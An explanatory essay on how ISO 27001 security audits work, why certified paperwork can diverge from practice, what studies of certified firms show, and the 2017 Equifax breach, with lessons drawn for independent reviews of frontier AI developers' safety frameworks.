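# ISO 27001 certification, paper compliance, and the auditing of AI developers' safety frameworks

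## What an ISO 27001 audit checks, and how paperwork can part from practice

ISO/IEC 27001, or ISO 27001, is the main international standard for managing information security. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish it jointly. It first appeared in 2005 as the successor to a British standard, BS 7799, and the current edition dates from October 2022. An organisation that meets the requirements can hire an outside firm to audit it and issue a certificate, which it can show to customers and regulators. *The ISO/IEC 27001 information security management standard* (Culot, Nassimbeni and colleagues, 2021) ranks it third among ISO certifications worldwide, after those for quality management and environmental management. Some large buyers require it, including Netflix for its post-production partners.

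Critics have complained for about as long as the ISO 27001 certificate has existed that it attests to documents more than to working security. The complaint now matters outside information security. Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish safety frameworks, which are documents on how they will keep severe risks in check. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, proposed that independent reviewers check whether the companies follow these frameworks, using methods from industries with a longer history of audit, including cybersecurity. Such reviews may have the same weakness, so this section goes through an ISO 27001 audit in some detail to show where it could arise.

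### What the organisation must do, and what it decides for itself

The auditor certifies an information security management system, or ISMS, which is the set of policies, roles, risk assessments and controls an organisation uses to manage information security. A control is a measure for reducing a risk, such as removing a person's account within a day of their leaving.

An organisation that claims conformity with ISO 27001 must meet every requirement in clauses 4 to 10 (ISO/IEC, 2022). These clauses cover management. Senior managers must adopt a security policy, assign responsibilities and provide the resources. Staff must know the policy and the consequences of ignoring it. The organisation must keep records, audit itself at planned intervals and correct the problems it finds. The clauses do not set a minimum password length or a deadline for installing software patches.

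An organisation chooses its technical measures on the basis of a risk assessment. It first sets its criteria, including how much risk it will accept. It then identifies what could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its information (whether the information stays secret, correct and reachable), names an owner for each risk, estimates the consequences and the realistic likelihood, and ranks the risks. Next it decides how to treat each risk and which controls the treatment needs. After that, it compares those controls with Annex A, a reference list of 93 controls that runs from supplier contracts to malware protection, to catch anything necessary that it has overlooked. It can design its own controls and exclude ones on the list.

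The results go into the Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls the organisation considers necessary, why it included them, whether each one is in place, and why it excluded any Annex A controls. The risk owners then approve a treatment plan and formally accept the remaining risk.

The organisation also decides which parts of itself the management system covers, taking into account its dependencies on other organisations, and documents that scope. ISO/IEC 27006-1, the companion standard for firms that issue the certificates, notes that a management system can cover an entire organisation or only identified functions or sections of it (ISO/IEC, 2024). A company can therefore hold a valid certificate that covers only one product or one data centre. The logo on a company's website doesn't show what the certificate covers, so anyone who wants to check needs to ask for the scope statement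 and the Statement of Applicability.

This freedom has limits. An auditor can object when a company's own risk assessment identifies a danger and its Statement of Applicability includes nothing to address it. It is much harder to object to how much risk the company accepts, because that is the company's decision. ISO/IEC describe the standard as a means of assessing "the organization's ability to meet the organization's own information security requirements". There is a good reason for this approach, since a bank and a five-person software firm face different threats and a single list of compulsory measures would suit neither. But researchers disagree about how well it works, according to the literature that Culot and colleagues reviewed. Some praise the flexibility, while others object that organisations are told what to achieve but must work out how themselves, which can leave the risk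 analysis inaccurate and heavily dependent on whoever is in charge of it.

### The audit, step by step

Firms called certification bodies, not ISO itself, audit organisations and issue ISO 27001 certificates. They work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to audits of every kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 27006-1, which adds requirements for information security.

An organisation applying for an audit tells the certification body what the scope is, how many people work within it and at which sites. The certification body then calculates how many auditor-days the job needs, following a binding annex on audit time in ISO/IEC 27006-1. According to the detailed contents of the final draft by ISO/IEC (2023), the calculation starts from the number of people working under the organisation's control, then applies adjustment factors, with a limit on how far the total may move. The 2024 edition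 also introduced what ANSI, the American standards institute, calls an "effective number of personnel", for workforces in which many people perform identical activities. Certification bodies compete for clients, so without a binding rule the cheapest quote would tend to come with the shortest audit.

Stage 1 is mostly a document review. The auditor reads the scope, the policy, the risk assessment and the Statement of Applicability, checks that internal audits and management reviews are under way, and judges whether the organisation is ready for the main visit. A company with large gaps in its documents learns about them at this stage and usually postpones the main visit.

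In stage 2 the auditor tries to establish whether the organisation does what its documents describe, and whether the system is effective. For *Making Sense of Certification Internalization*, Danylak, Lins and colleagues (2022) interviewed people at five IT service providers and at eight certification bodies or related organisations about how auditors do this. Auditors took their evidence mainly from the documents that the certification scheme requires, but they also interviewed staff and sometimes ran technical tests. Because the criteria are abstract, auditors have to decide what would count as meeting them at each company, and they draw on their background, experience and any earlier dealings with the company to do so.

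An auditor records an unmet requirement as a nonconformity, which is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results and minor otherwise. The certification body can issue a certificate only after verifying that the company has corrected every major nonconformity. For a minor one, an acceptable plan is enough. In practice, the grading involves some argument. Danylak and colleagues heard of certification teams (the employees and consultants who prepare a company for its audit) explaining why a criterion could not apply to their systems, and of some who persuaded the auditor to interpret the criterion itself differently. They also heard of teams who deliberately pointed auditors to failings, because an outside finding would get them a budget that an internal complaint had not.

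If the certification body is satisfied, someone who took no part in the audit makes the decision to certify. The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a calendar year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the system, and carry out a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. These visits put some pressure on companies to fix problems. One auditor told Danylak and colleagues of a recommendation that nearly became a major nonconformity over two years "because it was simply not done". Companies that sought the certificate only because customers wanted it sometimes came to find it useful after several rounds of audits, though the companies that agreed to be interviewed gave more positive accounts than the auditors did.

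ISO's page for ISO/IEC 27006-1 says that "to trust the certificate, one must trust the certifier." National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom and ANAB in the United States, assess certification bodies against both rulebooks, in part by sending assessors to watch an audit, and accredit those that pass. In most places accreditation is not a legal requirement, and a firm without it can still sell certificates, so it is worth checking a certificate for the accreditation mark.

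The audited organisation chooses the certification body and pays its fee. ISO/IEC 17021-1 acknowledges that this threatens impartiality. Its safeguards include banning certification bodies from selling management-system consultancy and keeping auditors out of the certification decision. A client can still switch to another certification body after an unpleasant audit.

### Decoupling

Sociologists call the separation of formal rules from daily work decoupling. *Institutionalized Organizations*, a 1977 article by John Meyer and Brian Rowan, argues that organisations in the same field come to have similar formal structures because they often adopt what the people they depend on regard as proper, whether or not it makes the work go better. A school or hospital that lacks the expected departments and procedures loses legitimacy, and with it resources. But structures adopted for this reason can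 get in the way of the work, so organisations keep them in place for outsiders and let daily activity run differently. This matters for audits because, as Meyer and Rowan noted, such an organisation has an interest in keeping inspection ceremonial, since a searching inspection would expose the separation.

On this account, decoupling need not involve fraud. It is enough that the people who write the policy and the people who do the work face different pressures, and that no one with authority looks closely at both.

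Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), distinguished two kinds of gap. The older kind is between policy and practice, where people do not follow the written rule. The newer kind is between means and ends, where people follow the rule but it does not produce its intended result. For example, staff who must change their passwords every ninety days may comply by raising the digit at the end of the old one. The records show perfect compliance, but an attacker who has the old password needs only a few guesses to find the new one. Bromley and Powell argued that the means-ends gap had become more common because outside scrutiny had grown. Organisations under pressure to show that they carry out their policies do carry them out, and put real effort into it, in fields where nobody can easily measure whether the activity helps.

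An auditor can find a policy-practice gap by comparing records with rules, but that comparison can't reveal a means-ends gap, because the records and rules agree. Research on certification has concentrated on policy-practice gaps. For example, Danylak and colleagues distinguish superficial from substantive implementation by how far a certified company works the criteria into its daily practice.

### Siponen's objection and the standard's defence

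The best-known criticism of security standards on this point comes from Mikko Siponen, a Finnish researcher in information systems. Siponen (2003), in *Information Security Management Standards*, examined the evidence behind BS 7799 and two similar documents. The justification offered was common practice: large, experienced organisations did these things, so others should. Siponen replied that what some organisations do does not settle what others ought to do. In his example, a company installs a firewall and break-ins fall. The firewall may have worked, but staff may instead have become more watchful because someone was measuring, or it may have been a quiet few months. Even if the firewall did work there, that would not show that it would work at other companies, and those who wrote the standards had published no data that would let anyone check. Siponen and Willison (2009), in *Information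 security management standards*, examined a slightly larger set and again found the guidelines generic, with too little attention to how organisations differ.

Between those two papers, Siponen published a short opinion piece, *Information Security Standards Focus on the Existence of Process, Not Its Content* (2006). It argued that an organisation may have every prescribed security process and still not achieve what the processes are for. For example, an organisation can hold the security training a standard calls for without anyone behaving more safely afterwards. Donn Parker, author of *Fighting Computer Crime*, wrote in to agree that the standards of the day provided "little more than safeguard processes" and did not specify good practice.

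Some of this is out of date. The 1993 text of BS 7799 named key controls for all organisations, which made it easy to criticise. Under the 2022 edition of ISO 27001, an organisation starts from its own risks and uses the list of controls as a cross-check. This is roughly what Siponen wanted when he argued that an organisation should start from its own security requirements. But now that companies no longer all have to apply the same key controls, an outsider has to find out which ones a compliant company has in place.

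The rules also require auditors to check whether the management system works, which answers the charge that they look only for the existence of a process. Clause 9.1 requires the organisation to evaluate "the effectiveness of the information security management system", and clause 9.2 requires internal audits of whether the system works as well as whether it conforms. Senior managers must ensure that the system achieves its intended outcomes. The stage 2 audit explicitly covers effectiveness, so an auditor who only confirmed that a policy document exists would be doing the job badly by the profession's own rules.

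The defence only partly answers the objection. Clause 9.1 lets the organisation decide what to measure, which methods to use, and who does the measuring. ISO/IEC add that valid methods should give comparable and reproducible results, but a count of tickets closed per month meets that criterion. So a company can have a process for evaluating effectiveness, and an auditor can confirm that the process runs, without either of them learning whether an attacker could get in. Siponen's point therefore also applies to the evaluation process.

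The certification rules allow an auditor to go further. ISO/IEC 27006-1 has an annex on reviewing the controls an organisation has implemented, and the final draft gives it separate columns for "system testing" and "visual inspection". That annex is informative, meaning that it offers guidance, whereas the annex on audit time is binding. A certification body therefore has to spend roughly the prescribed number of days on an audit, but has considerable discretion over whether to spend any of that time testing systems. ISO/IEC caution, in a note to the definition of a control, that "controls may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect." The rules don't show how often auditors use their discretion to check this, and Culot and colleagues found few studies of whether certified companies follow their own documents.

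### One control at three depths

When someone leaves an organisation, perhaps on bad terms, an account that stays active lets them, or an attacker who obtains their old password, log in. Under Annex A's control on access rights, an organisation removes access in accordance with its own policy, so it chooses the deadline. For example, a company with 1,000 employees and about 200 leavers a year might have a written policy that IT will disable all of a leaver's accounts within one day of departure.

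An existence check establishes that the control is written down. The auditor confirms that the access policy contains the rule, that a manager approved the current version, and that the Statement of Applicability marks the control as implemented. This takes minutes and would reveal little except whether the company had ever considered the control.

For an operation check, the auditor looks for records showing that people carried out the control. She asks the personnel department for a list of everyone who left in the past year, picks some names, and compares each leaving date with the time IT closed the removal ticket. If tickets are missing or a week late, she has found a policy-practice gap. A hurried auditor might still miss gaps. If the list comes from the ticketing system instead, it includes only the leavers IT heard about, so it omits people whose accounts nobody was told to remove.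 Contractors may not appear on either list. A closed ticket also shows only that someone marked the removal as done, so the account could still be active.

In an outcome test, the auditor checks the live system. She, or a technician she is watching, exports every enabled account from each system in scope and matches the export against the list of leavers. Or she arranges for a test employee to "leave" and tries that person's credentials two days later. She may find that leavers' accounts are disabled in the central directory, but that the customer database, which keeps its own passwords, still admits four people who left in spring. She may also find that a leaver's account is gone, but a program he wrote still runs with an access key he created, and he has a copy of the key. No ticket would reveal this. In that case IT followed the written rule exactly, but the company has a means-ends gap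 because the rule covers accounts and the danger was continued access.

The deeper checks cost more and disrupt the client more. An outcome test needs access to production systems, someone competent to interpret the result, and the client's consent to having an outsider near live data. It also covers only one point in time, so a clean export in June doesn't prove that the process worked in February. The operation check covers the whole year, though thinly. A good audit of an important control would use both.

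### What a sample misses

Auditors check only a sample of records. Suppose a fraction *p* of all removals fail, and the auditor draws *n* removals at random. Each draw has a probability of 1 − *p* of showing a successful removal, so the chance that the sample contains no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 5% of removals fail, that chance is about 28% for a sample of 25 and about 5% for a sample of 60.

| Share of removals that fail | Chance that a sample of 25 shows none | Chance that a sample of 60 shows none |
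|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 55% |
| 5% | 28% | 5% |
| 10% | 7% | under 1% |

For the imaginary company, a 5% failure rate means that ten former employees a year keep their access, and an attacker needs only one such account. Yet an honest auditor who checked 25 randomly chosen records would find no failures more than a quarter of the time, and would report that the control operated without exception. (Allowing for there being only 200 leavers lowers the figure slightly, to about 25%.) The auditor would find exactly one failure about another 36% of the time. The company could plausibly explain a single late removal among 25 as a lapse, and the auditor could plausibly grade it as minor. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure, the auditor needs 59 records if the failure rate is 5%, and 299 if it is 1%, which is more leavers than the company has.

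These figures are optimistic because they assume that the sample is random and that the auditor recognises any failure in it. If the client picks the records, or tidies them after hearing which ones the auditor wants, the formula no longer applies. A larger sample would not fix this. Nor would it reveal the copied access key, because every removal in the sample would be a success by the company's own definition. Sampling error limits an audit's ability to find gaps between policy and practice, but for some controls the auditor can avoid sampling altogether, since a computer can match all 200 leavers against all enabled accounts about as easily as it can match 25.

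### Safety frameworks, compliance and adequacy

In the AI industry, a safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. These are typically catastrophic risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or a loss of human control over the system. Homewood and colleagues counted twelve companies that had published a framework by May 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

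Homewood and colleagues distinguish two kinds of outside review. In a compliance review, an independent party checks whether the company follows its own framework. In an adequacy review, the reviewer assesses whether the framework, and the way the company implements it, are good enough to keep risk at an acceptable level. These correspond closely to the two kinds of decoupling, since a compliance review looks for a policy-practice gap and an adequacy review is needed to find a means-ends gap. A developer could pass a compliance review even if its framework required extra safeguards only at a level of danger that most experts would consider far too high.

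An ISO 27001 audit is closer to a compliance review than to an adequacy review. A certified company chooses its own controls and tolerance for risk, but it must follow management clauses that outsiders wrote and justify what it leaves out against an external list. This gives ISO an advantage over Homewood and colleagues' proposal, in which the reviewer measures the developer against a text that the developer wrote.

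The proposal also allows for reviews of very different depth, depending on which of four kinds of evidence they use. Structural evidence, such as published policies and organisation charts, shows how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence consists of internal reports and documentation on how it puts those intentions into effect. Operational evidence, gathered through interviews and outside inquiries, shows how staff carry out the procedures. Technical evidence covers the models, monitoring systems and code. In the "minimalist" version, a large accounting firm looks only at structural evidence, which amounts to an existence check. The "comprehensive" version uses all four kinds and brings in subject specialists. To make the framework testable, the reviewer can also translate it into a list of controls and check each one, much as an ISO auditor works through a Statement of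 Applicability. Under a voluntary scheme, the developer that commissions the review chooses its depth, and it has a financial reason to prefer the shallow version because reviewers' fees generally rise with the hours they spend.

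## What studies of certified firms have found

Most research on how often certified firms ignore their own documents concerns two standards older than ISO 27001: ISO 9001 for quality management and ISO 14001 for environmental management. A count that ISO published in 2020 found 36,362 valid ISO 27001 certificates, compared with nearly 900,000 for ISO 9001 and over 300,000 for ISO 14001, according to *Information security management in ICT and non-ICT sector companies* (Mirtsch, Blind and colleagues, 2021).

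Certification bodies audit all three kinds of management system under the same general rules, so a finding about one standard may well hold for another. If anything, the gap between paper and practice should be smaller for the older standards, because customers return faulty parts, while a security hole can go unnoticed for years.

### Certificates held for show

Researchers call certification symbolic when an organisation does barely enough to pass its audit and leaves its daily work unchanged, which is a form of decoupling. Danylak and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that this happens. Naveh and Marcus (2004) asked when ISO 9000, the family of quality standards that includes ISO 9001, leads to better performance. Aravind and Christmann (2011) asked whether the quality of a facility's ISO 14001 implementation affects its environmental performance. Both pairs of researchers assumed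 that holders of the same certificate differ in what they have done to earn it.

Georgiev and Georgiev (2023), in *Decoupling of a management standard*, studied 21 Bulgarian organisations with ISO 9001 certificates. They found that managers deliberately ignored some rules, mainly those on the commitment of top management and on documentation, although the organisations had formally adopted these rules and auditors had certified that they complied. Georgiev and Georgiev argue that ISO should make its standards more flexible, because managers were working around universal requirements that did not suit their organisations. ISO 27001 already allows a good deal of flexibility in the choice of controls, so the pressure to cheat may be weaker under that standard. Twenty-one case studies from one country can't show how common these policy-practice gaps are, even for ISO 9001.

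There is little direct evidence on ISO 27001 itself. Culot and colleagues reviewed 96 works published up to November 2020. One described a "cosmetic and not substantial" application of the standard, and another reported that some companies "put in as little effort as possible". The review lists four papers under symbolic or informal implementation, but that heading also covers companies that follow the standard and never seek a certificate.

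The interviews by Danylak and colleagues go into more detail, though they too are only partly about ISO 27001. The team first reviewed 60 articles, but these were overwhelmingly about ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, so it then held 16 interviews with 19 people. In its tally of the certifications the interviewees worked with, ISO 27001 appears twice and a scheme for European data protection law four times. One IT provider had to meet a criterion that required a record of how it processed personal data, but it had no tool for keeping one. Its certification team decided that "it [is] enough to know where to find the information" and built nothing. Danylak and colleagues give this as an example of fitting a criterion to existing practice, and do not call it symbolic. The decision might have been a sensible way to save effort, but an outsider would find it hard to tell that from doing the minimum.

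Many certificates are also narrow in scope. Of the 125 certified German companies that Mirtsch and colleagues surveyed, 54 had certified the whole organisation, 61 only their IT, and 10 some other part.

Researchers have documented symbolic certification fairly well for ISO 27001's sister standards. They have some reports of it for ISO 27001 itself, but no estimate of how many ISO 27001 certificates are symbolic.

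### What share prices and accounts can reveal

Studies of what certification achieves have mostly measured financial outcomes, because companies publish their finances but hide their security failures. The usual method is an event study. For the day a company announces its certificate, the researcher estimates the return its shares would have earned if they had moved with the market as usual, then subtracts that from the actual return. The researcher attributes the difference, called the "abnormal" return, to the news.

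The results conflict. Tejay and Shoraka (2011) studied 32 US companies and found no significant effect, and Hsu and colleagues (2016) found none for 25 companies in Europe and the United States. Samples that small could easily miss a modest effect. Deane and colleagues (2019) studied announcements from 111 US-listed firms and found that share prices rose, with larger rises for manufacturers, financial firms and recently certified companies. Malliouris and Simpson (2019) used an international sample and found that prices fell, according to a summary in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* by Gandal, Moore and colleagues.

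Even a consistent rise in share prices would be little evidence of better security. Investors care about future profit, which a certificate can raise by letting a company bid for contracts that require one, even if its security has not changed. Investors also read much the same press release whether a company has rebuilt its access controls or only tidied its documents. They may believe that certified companies suffer fewer breaches, but their belief is not evidence that this is true.

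Garg and colleagues (2025) came somewhat closer to measuring security. They compared US-listed firms that had suffered breaches with firms that had not, and asked whether certification reduced the risk of a share-price crash. Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen report in *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* that certification did not entirely prevent crashes, though it may have softened the market's reaction after a breach had occurred.

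Podrecca (2023), in *ISO/IEC 27001*, studied 143 US-listed companies that obtained certificates between 2005 and 2018. Other researchers tend to group this work with the share-price studies, but Podrecca used company accounts. For each certified company, Podrecca picked uncertified ones in the same industry where possible, with between half and twice the assets and nearly the same performance two years before certification. There were about seven matches per company on average. The expected performance of a certified company is then its own starting level plus the median change among its matches:

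abnormal performance = (certified company's change) − (median change of its matches)

If a certified company's return on assets goes from 6% to 9% while its matches go from 6% to 7%, its abnormal performance is two percentage points. Podrecca found a median abnormal gain in return on assets of about 1.6 points over the four years from two years before certification to two years after. Operating income per employee also rose, but the gain became clear only in the second year after certification. Sales grew abnormally in the year before certification, by a median of 4.5 points, but had no significant abnormal gain in the two years after it.

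This is decent evidence against the complaint that certification is only a burden, though it doesn't show that the certificate caused the gains. Podrecca checked that certified companies were not already pulling ahead a year earlier, which rules out a long-running trend but not a change of plan. A company that decides to sell to large corporations may hire a sales team and apply for a certificate in the same year, and the calculation would attribute the effects of both to the certificate. Podrecca offers two commercial explanations for the early sales growth. Customers may require certification before they start a relationship, or dealings with buyers may become smoother while a company prepares for it. One of Podrecca's theoretical reasons for expecting higher profits was that the standard prevents accidents, but the study did not count accidents.

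### Whether certified firms suffer fewer breaches

*Adoption of the Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC 27001* (Mirtsch, 2023) comes closest to a direct comparison. Mirtsch surveyed 180 German organisations through trade associations, certification bodies and chambers of commerce. Of these, 53 had adopted ISO 27001, 20 with a certificate and 33 without. Mirtsch asked the organisations whether they had ever had an incident that affected the confidentiality, integrity or availability of important information.

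Mirtsch concluded that adopters had suffered fewer breaches. The published counts point the other way. Subtracting the adopters from the whole sample gives the figures for everyone else:

| | Had an incident | Had none | Didn't know or didn't answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters of ISO 27001 | 16 | 18 | 19 | 53 |
| Other organisations | 28 | 72 | 27 | 127 |

30% of adopters reported an incident, against 22% of the others. Among those who gave a definite answer, the figures are 47% and 28%. In 2026, Özmen and colleagues nevertheless repeated the claim that certified organisations had experienced fewer breaches. The table can't support that claim, because it does not separate certified adopters from uncertified ones.

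The table does not show that the standard does harm, either. The gap between 30% and 22% could be chance in a sample of this size. Adopters were also larger (about 45% had more than a thousand employees, against 35% of the rest), and large organisations attract more attacks. Organisations that keep proper logs also notice incidents that careless ones miss. Adopting the standard after an incident would produce the same pattern, but adopters gave that motive one of their lowest ratings. More than a third of adopters did not know or would not say, which is enough to change the result in either direction.

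Counting certificates among companies known to have been breached can show that certified companies get breached, but not whether they get breached more or less often than others. Suppose 20 of 40 companies with publicised breaches were certified. To interpret that figure, we need to know what share of all comparable companies hold a certificate. If half do, certification appears to make no difference. If four-fifths do, it looks protective, and if one-fifth do, it looks harmful. Publicised breaches are also a biased sample. Breaches at large, well-known companies are more likely to reach the press, and large companies are more likely to be certified, so a list of famous breaches will contain many certificates whatever effect certification has.

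Toftegaard (2022) looked at the technical security of Norwegian electricity grid operators rather than breach counts. Gandal and colleagues describe the results on the effect of ISO 27001 certification as mixed.

No one appears to have published a credible comparison of how often certified and uncertified companies of similar size, in the same industry and over the same years, suffer breaches, which is what a customer would want to know. Only three of the works that Culot and colleagues reviewed focused on the effects of certification. Two were share-price studies and the third was a conceptual argument. Özmen and colleagues summarise more financial studies and surveys. A comparison of breach rates is difficult partly because companies are reluctant to disclose security incidents to researchers. ISO also does not collect the names of certified companies from certification bodies, so Podrecca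 had to assemble a sample from press announcements.

### Evidence on the controls themselves

The case for certification would be stronger if the controls it is meant to encourage were known to work. Until recently there was little good evidence that they do, partly because a breach can itself lead to more security spending. Angst and colleagues (2017), who distinguished symbolic from substantive adoption in US hospitals, found that hospitals that invested more in security were more likely to have had a breach. Kwon and Johnson (2014) separated spending before a breach from spending afterwards, and found that hospitals that had invested beforehand were less likely to be breached later. Gandal and colleagues, who summarise both studies, set out to address this timing problem across a whole economy.

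Gandal and colleagues used a mandatory official survey of a sample of Israeli firms with more than ten employees, excluding firms in finance, health, education and agriculture. It asked about 20 security measures and whether the firm had handled a cyberattack in the past 12 months. The analysis covers the 993 firms that knew of a set of security guidelines the government issued in 2017. These firms used 15 of the 20 measures on average, and 37% had all six that Gandal and colleagues regard as basic: a strong password policy, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption.

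A simple comparison gives the wrong sign. Each additional measure goes with a rise of 2.3 percentage points in the chance of an incident, because firms buy security after an attack and because attractive targets buy more of it. To get round this, Gandal and colleagues used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how many measures a firm has but has no other connection to whether it suffers an incident. Their instrument was whether the firm said it had fully implemented the 2017 guidelines, as 384 of the firms did. There are two equations:

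*S* = *X*γ + δ*I* + *u*

*Y* = *X*α + β*S* + ε

Here *Y* is 1 if the firm had an incident and 0 if not, *S* is the number of measures, *I* is 1 if the firm implemented the guidelines, and *X* stands for characteristics that attract attackers, such as size, industry and use of cloud services. The terms *u* and ε are whatever the equations leave unexplained. The quantity of interest is β, the effect of one more measure.

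With a single yes-or-no instrument, the estimate of β is the difference in incident risk divided by the difference in the number of measures. After allowing for *X*, firms that implemented the guidelines had 1.24 more measures than those that didn't. The published coefficients imply that their chance of an incident was also about 5.8 percentage points lower. Dividing 5.8 by 1.24 gives a reduction of 4.7 points per measure. Implementing firms were also 15.4 points more likely to have all six basic measures, and dividing 5.8 by 0.154 gives a reduction of about 38 points for having all six. This is the source of the study's main result, that having all six cuts the chance of an incident from 80% to 42% for the riskiest firms.

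The estimate is imprecise, with a p-value of 0.09 and a conventional 95% interval that runs from a reduction of about 81 points to an increase of about 5. An "incident" here also includes attempted attacks that the firm had to deal with, and only about a tenth of the firms that had an incident reported any harm.

A larger doubt concerns the instrument. Gandal and colleagues interpret implementing the guidelines as a sign that a firm is vigilant, and they assume that vigilance reduces incidents only by leading the firm to adopt more measures. Their own data give some reason to question this:

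| Share of firms with an incident | Implemented the guidelines | Did not fully implement them |
|---|---|---|
| Had all six basic measures | 47% | 65% |
| Lacked at least one | 38% | 41% |

Among firms that claimed the same six measures, those that had implemented the guidelines had far fewer incidents. Gandal and colleagues think this is because the vigilant firms had their measures in place before the attacks, while many of the others added theirs afterwards. That is plausible, but a vigilant firm may also get more out of the same measure, for example because someone reads the malware alerts. If so, 38 points is too high an estimate of the measures' effect, because it includes some of the effect of what people did. Gandal and colleagues describe a bias in the other direction. Some firms will have implemented the guidelines because of an incident, which would make the true effect larger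 than their estimate.

On either reading, firms that had the measures and took them seriously did better than firms that merely had them, which is roughly what one would expect from the distinction between substantive and symbolic adoption. The study still isn't evidence about ISO 27001, because the guidelines were a different document, the firms reported on themselves, and a customer can't learn from an ISO 27001 certificate which of the six measures its holder uses.

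### Why some firms put a standard to use

Researchers usually divide the motives for certification into functionalist ones, which are about running the organisation better, and institutionalist ones, which are about satisfying outsiders such as customers, regulators and competitors. In the literature that Danylak and colleagues reviewed, superficial adoption was associated with institutionalist motives and with leaving employees out of the process, while substantive adoption was associated with functionalist motives and wide employee involvement. This finding mostly concerns ISO 9001 and ISO 14001.

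The German survey by Mirtsch and colleagues allows a rough check of whether customer pressure leads to hollow ISO 27001 certification. On a scale from 1 to 5, the 125 certified companies rated preventing incidents at 4.09 on average as a motive and customer demand at 3.94, so most seem to have had both motives. Customer demand was a much stronger motive in information and communication technology (4.37) than in other industries (3.29). Technology companies nevertheless reported about the same improvement in their information security (4.23) as the other companies (4.27), whereas they should have reported less if customer pressure led to hollow certification. This is weak evidence, because certified companies have every reason to speak well of their own security, but it doesn't support the idea that customer demand makes certification less effective.

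A company can follow ISO 27001 without paying anyone to audit it. Mirtsch's 2023 survey compared certified organisations with these uncertified adopters. The certified organisations reported a better reputation (3.4 against 2.5) and a larger increase in sales (2.8 against 1.8), and both differences were statistically significant. The uncertified adopters scored slightly higher on security (4.2 against 3.7), though that difference could be chance. At most 15 certified organisations answered each of these questions, so the evidence is limited. It suggests that any security benefit comes from following the standard, and that the certificate mainly helps with reputation and sales.

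It also matters who implements the standard. Culot and colleagues found several reports of IT departments doing so with little involvement from the rest of the business, and of organisations learning little from the outside consultants who helped them. German companies rated the need for consultants among the biggest obstacles, at 3.80. A company can pass an audit with documents that a consultant wrote, but its own staff have to follow them after the consultant leaves.

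Motives also change. Some companies interviewed by Danylak and colleagues came to value the certificate only after several audits. Podrecca's finding that productivity gains take about two years to appear fits with this, although the delay could have other causes. A study of companies in their first year of certification may therefore find more symbolic adoption than a study of the same companies five years later. The later study would also miss companies that had given up certification in the meantime, which would make its results look better than they should.

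There is some evidence that certification directly improves practice. Many of Danylak and colleagues' interviewees said that comparing the criteria with what their company actually did was one of the most valuable parts of the process, because it revealed things they had neglected. One provider began to check its employees' access rights in a more automated way and before problems arose. Van Wessel and de Vries (2013) studied six cases in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands and found, according to Mirtsch, that companies which adopted the standard improved the quality of their services, and that those which also obtained a certificate improved more. These accounts come from companies willing to be studied, and none includes a count of breaches, but they do describe changes in what people did.

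Customers can seldom see any of this. Özmen and colleagues searched the websites, annual reports and press releases of 97 large Finnish technology firms and found 35 with ISO 27001 certificates. Of those 35, 18 had put the certificate online, where readers could check what it covered, and 25 said their employees receive mandatory security training. Sixteen promoted their security work heavily, through webinars, podcasts and dedicated web pages, while 15 said almost nothing about it. The certified firms' public statements rarely mentioned a breach.

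## Equifax: a written patching rule and the 2017 breach

More is publicly known about the 2017 breach at Equifax than about most breaches, because Congress investigated it. Equifax is one of the three large American credit-reporting companies, which collect records of people's borrowing and sell them to lenders. Attackers entered through a flaw that Equifax's written rules required staff to fix within 48 hours, and the company held an ISO certificate for at least part of its security.

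The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, based its report *Data Protection* (2018) on documents from Equifax and its security consultant and on interviews with company officials. The report notes that GAO did not independently verify the company's controls, so its account of the causes is largely Equifax's own. Republican staff on the House Oversight Committee investigated in more depth. They spent 14 months on the case, reviewed over 122,000 pages of documents and interviewed three former employees directly involved with IT, according to the committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018). A Senate subcommittee published its own investigation, *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach*, in March 2019.

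### From the published flaw to the theft

On 7 March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, a free software package for building web applications, disclosed a flaw that let an outsider run commands on a server, and a fix was available. The US government's computer emergency team issued a warning on 8 March. On 9 March Equifax's security staff emailed it to more than 400 colleagues, telling them to install the fix within 48 hours, the deadline Equifax's patching policy set for all critical flaws.

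Nobody patched one of the systems that needed the fix, the online dispute portal where people upload documents to challenge errors in their credit reports. Equifax officials told GAO that the mailing list was out of date, so the warning did not reach the people who would have installed the patch. The Senate investigators found that the developer who knew the portal used Struts was not on the list, and that the developer's manager was on it but did not pass the message on.

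A week later, Equifax scanned its network for the flaw, but the scan missed the portal. Congressional investigators found that this happened because the scanner was set to search only the top-level directory, and the vulnerable software was in a directory below it.

The theft began on 13 May. The attackers used the portal to reach a store of unencrypted usernames and passwords, which let them move from the portal's three databases to 48 unrelated ones. They ran about 9,000 queries, far more than normal work would need, and no query limit stopped them. Then they removed the data in small amounts over encrypted connections.

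Equifax had a device for inspecting network traffic, which needed a valid digital certificate (a file that computers use to prove their identity, unrelated to ISO certification) to read encrypted traffic. The certificate had expired, so the device let encrypted traffic through unread. GAO put the expiry at about 10 months before the breach. The House Oversight Committee later concluded that the device had been unable to read encrypted traffic for 19 months, and that Equifax had let over 300 such certificates lapse, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains. On 29 July an administrator replaced the certificate, and inspection resumed and revealed signs of an intrusion. The attack had lasted about 76 days. Equifax first announced that it affected 143 million people in the United States, GAO reported at least 145.5 million, and the House investigators' final figure was 148 million.

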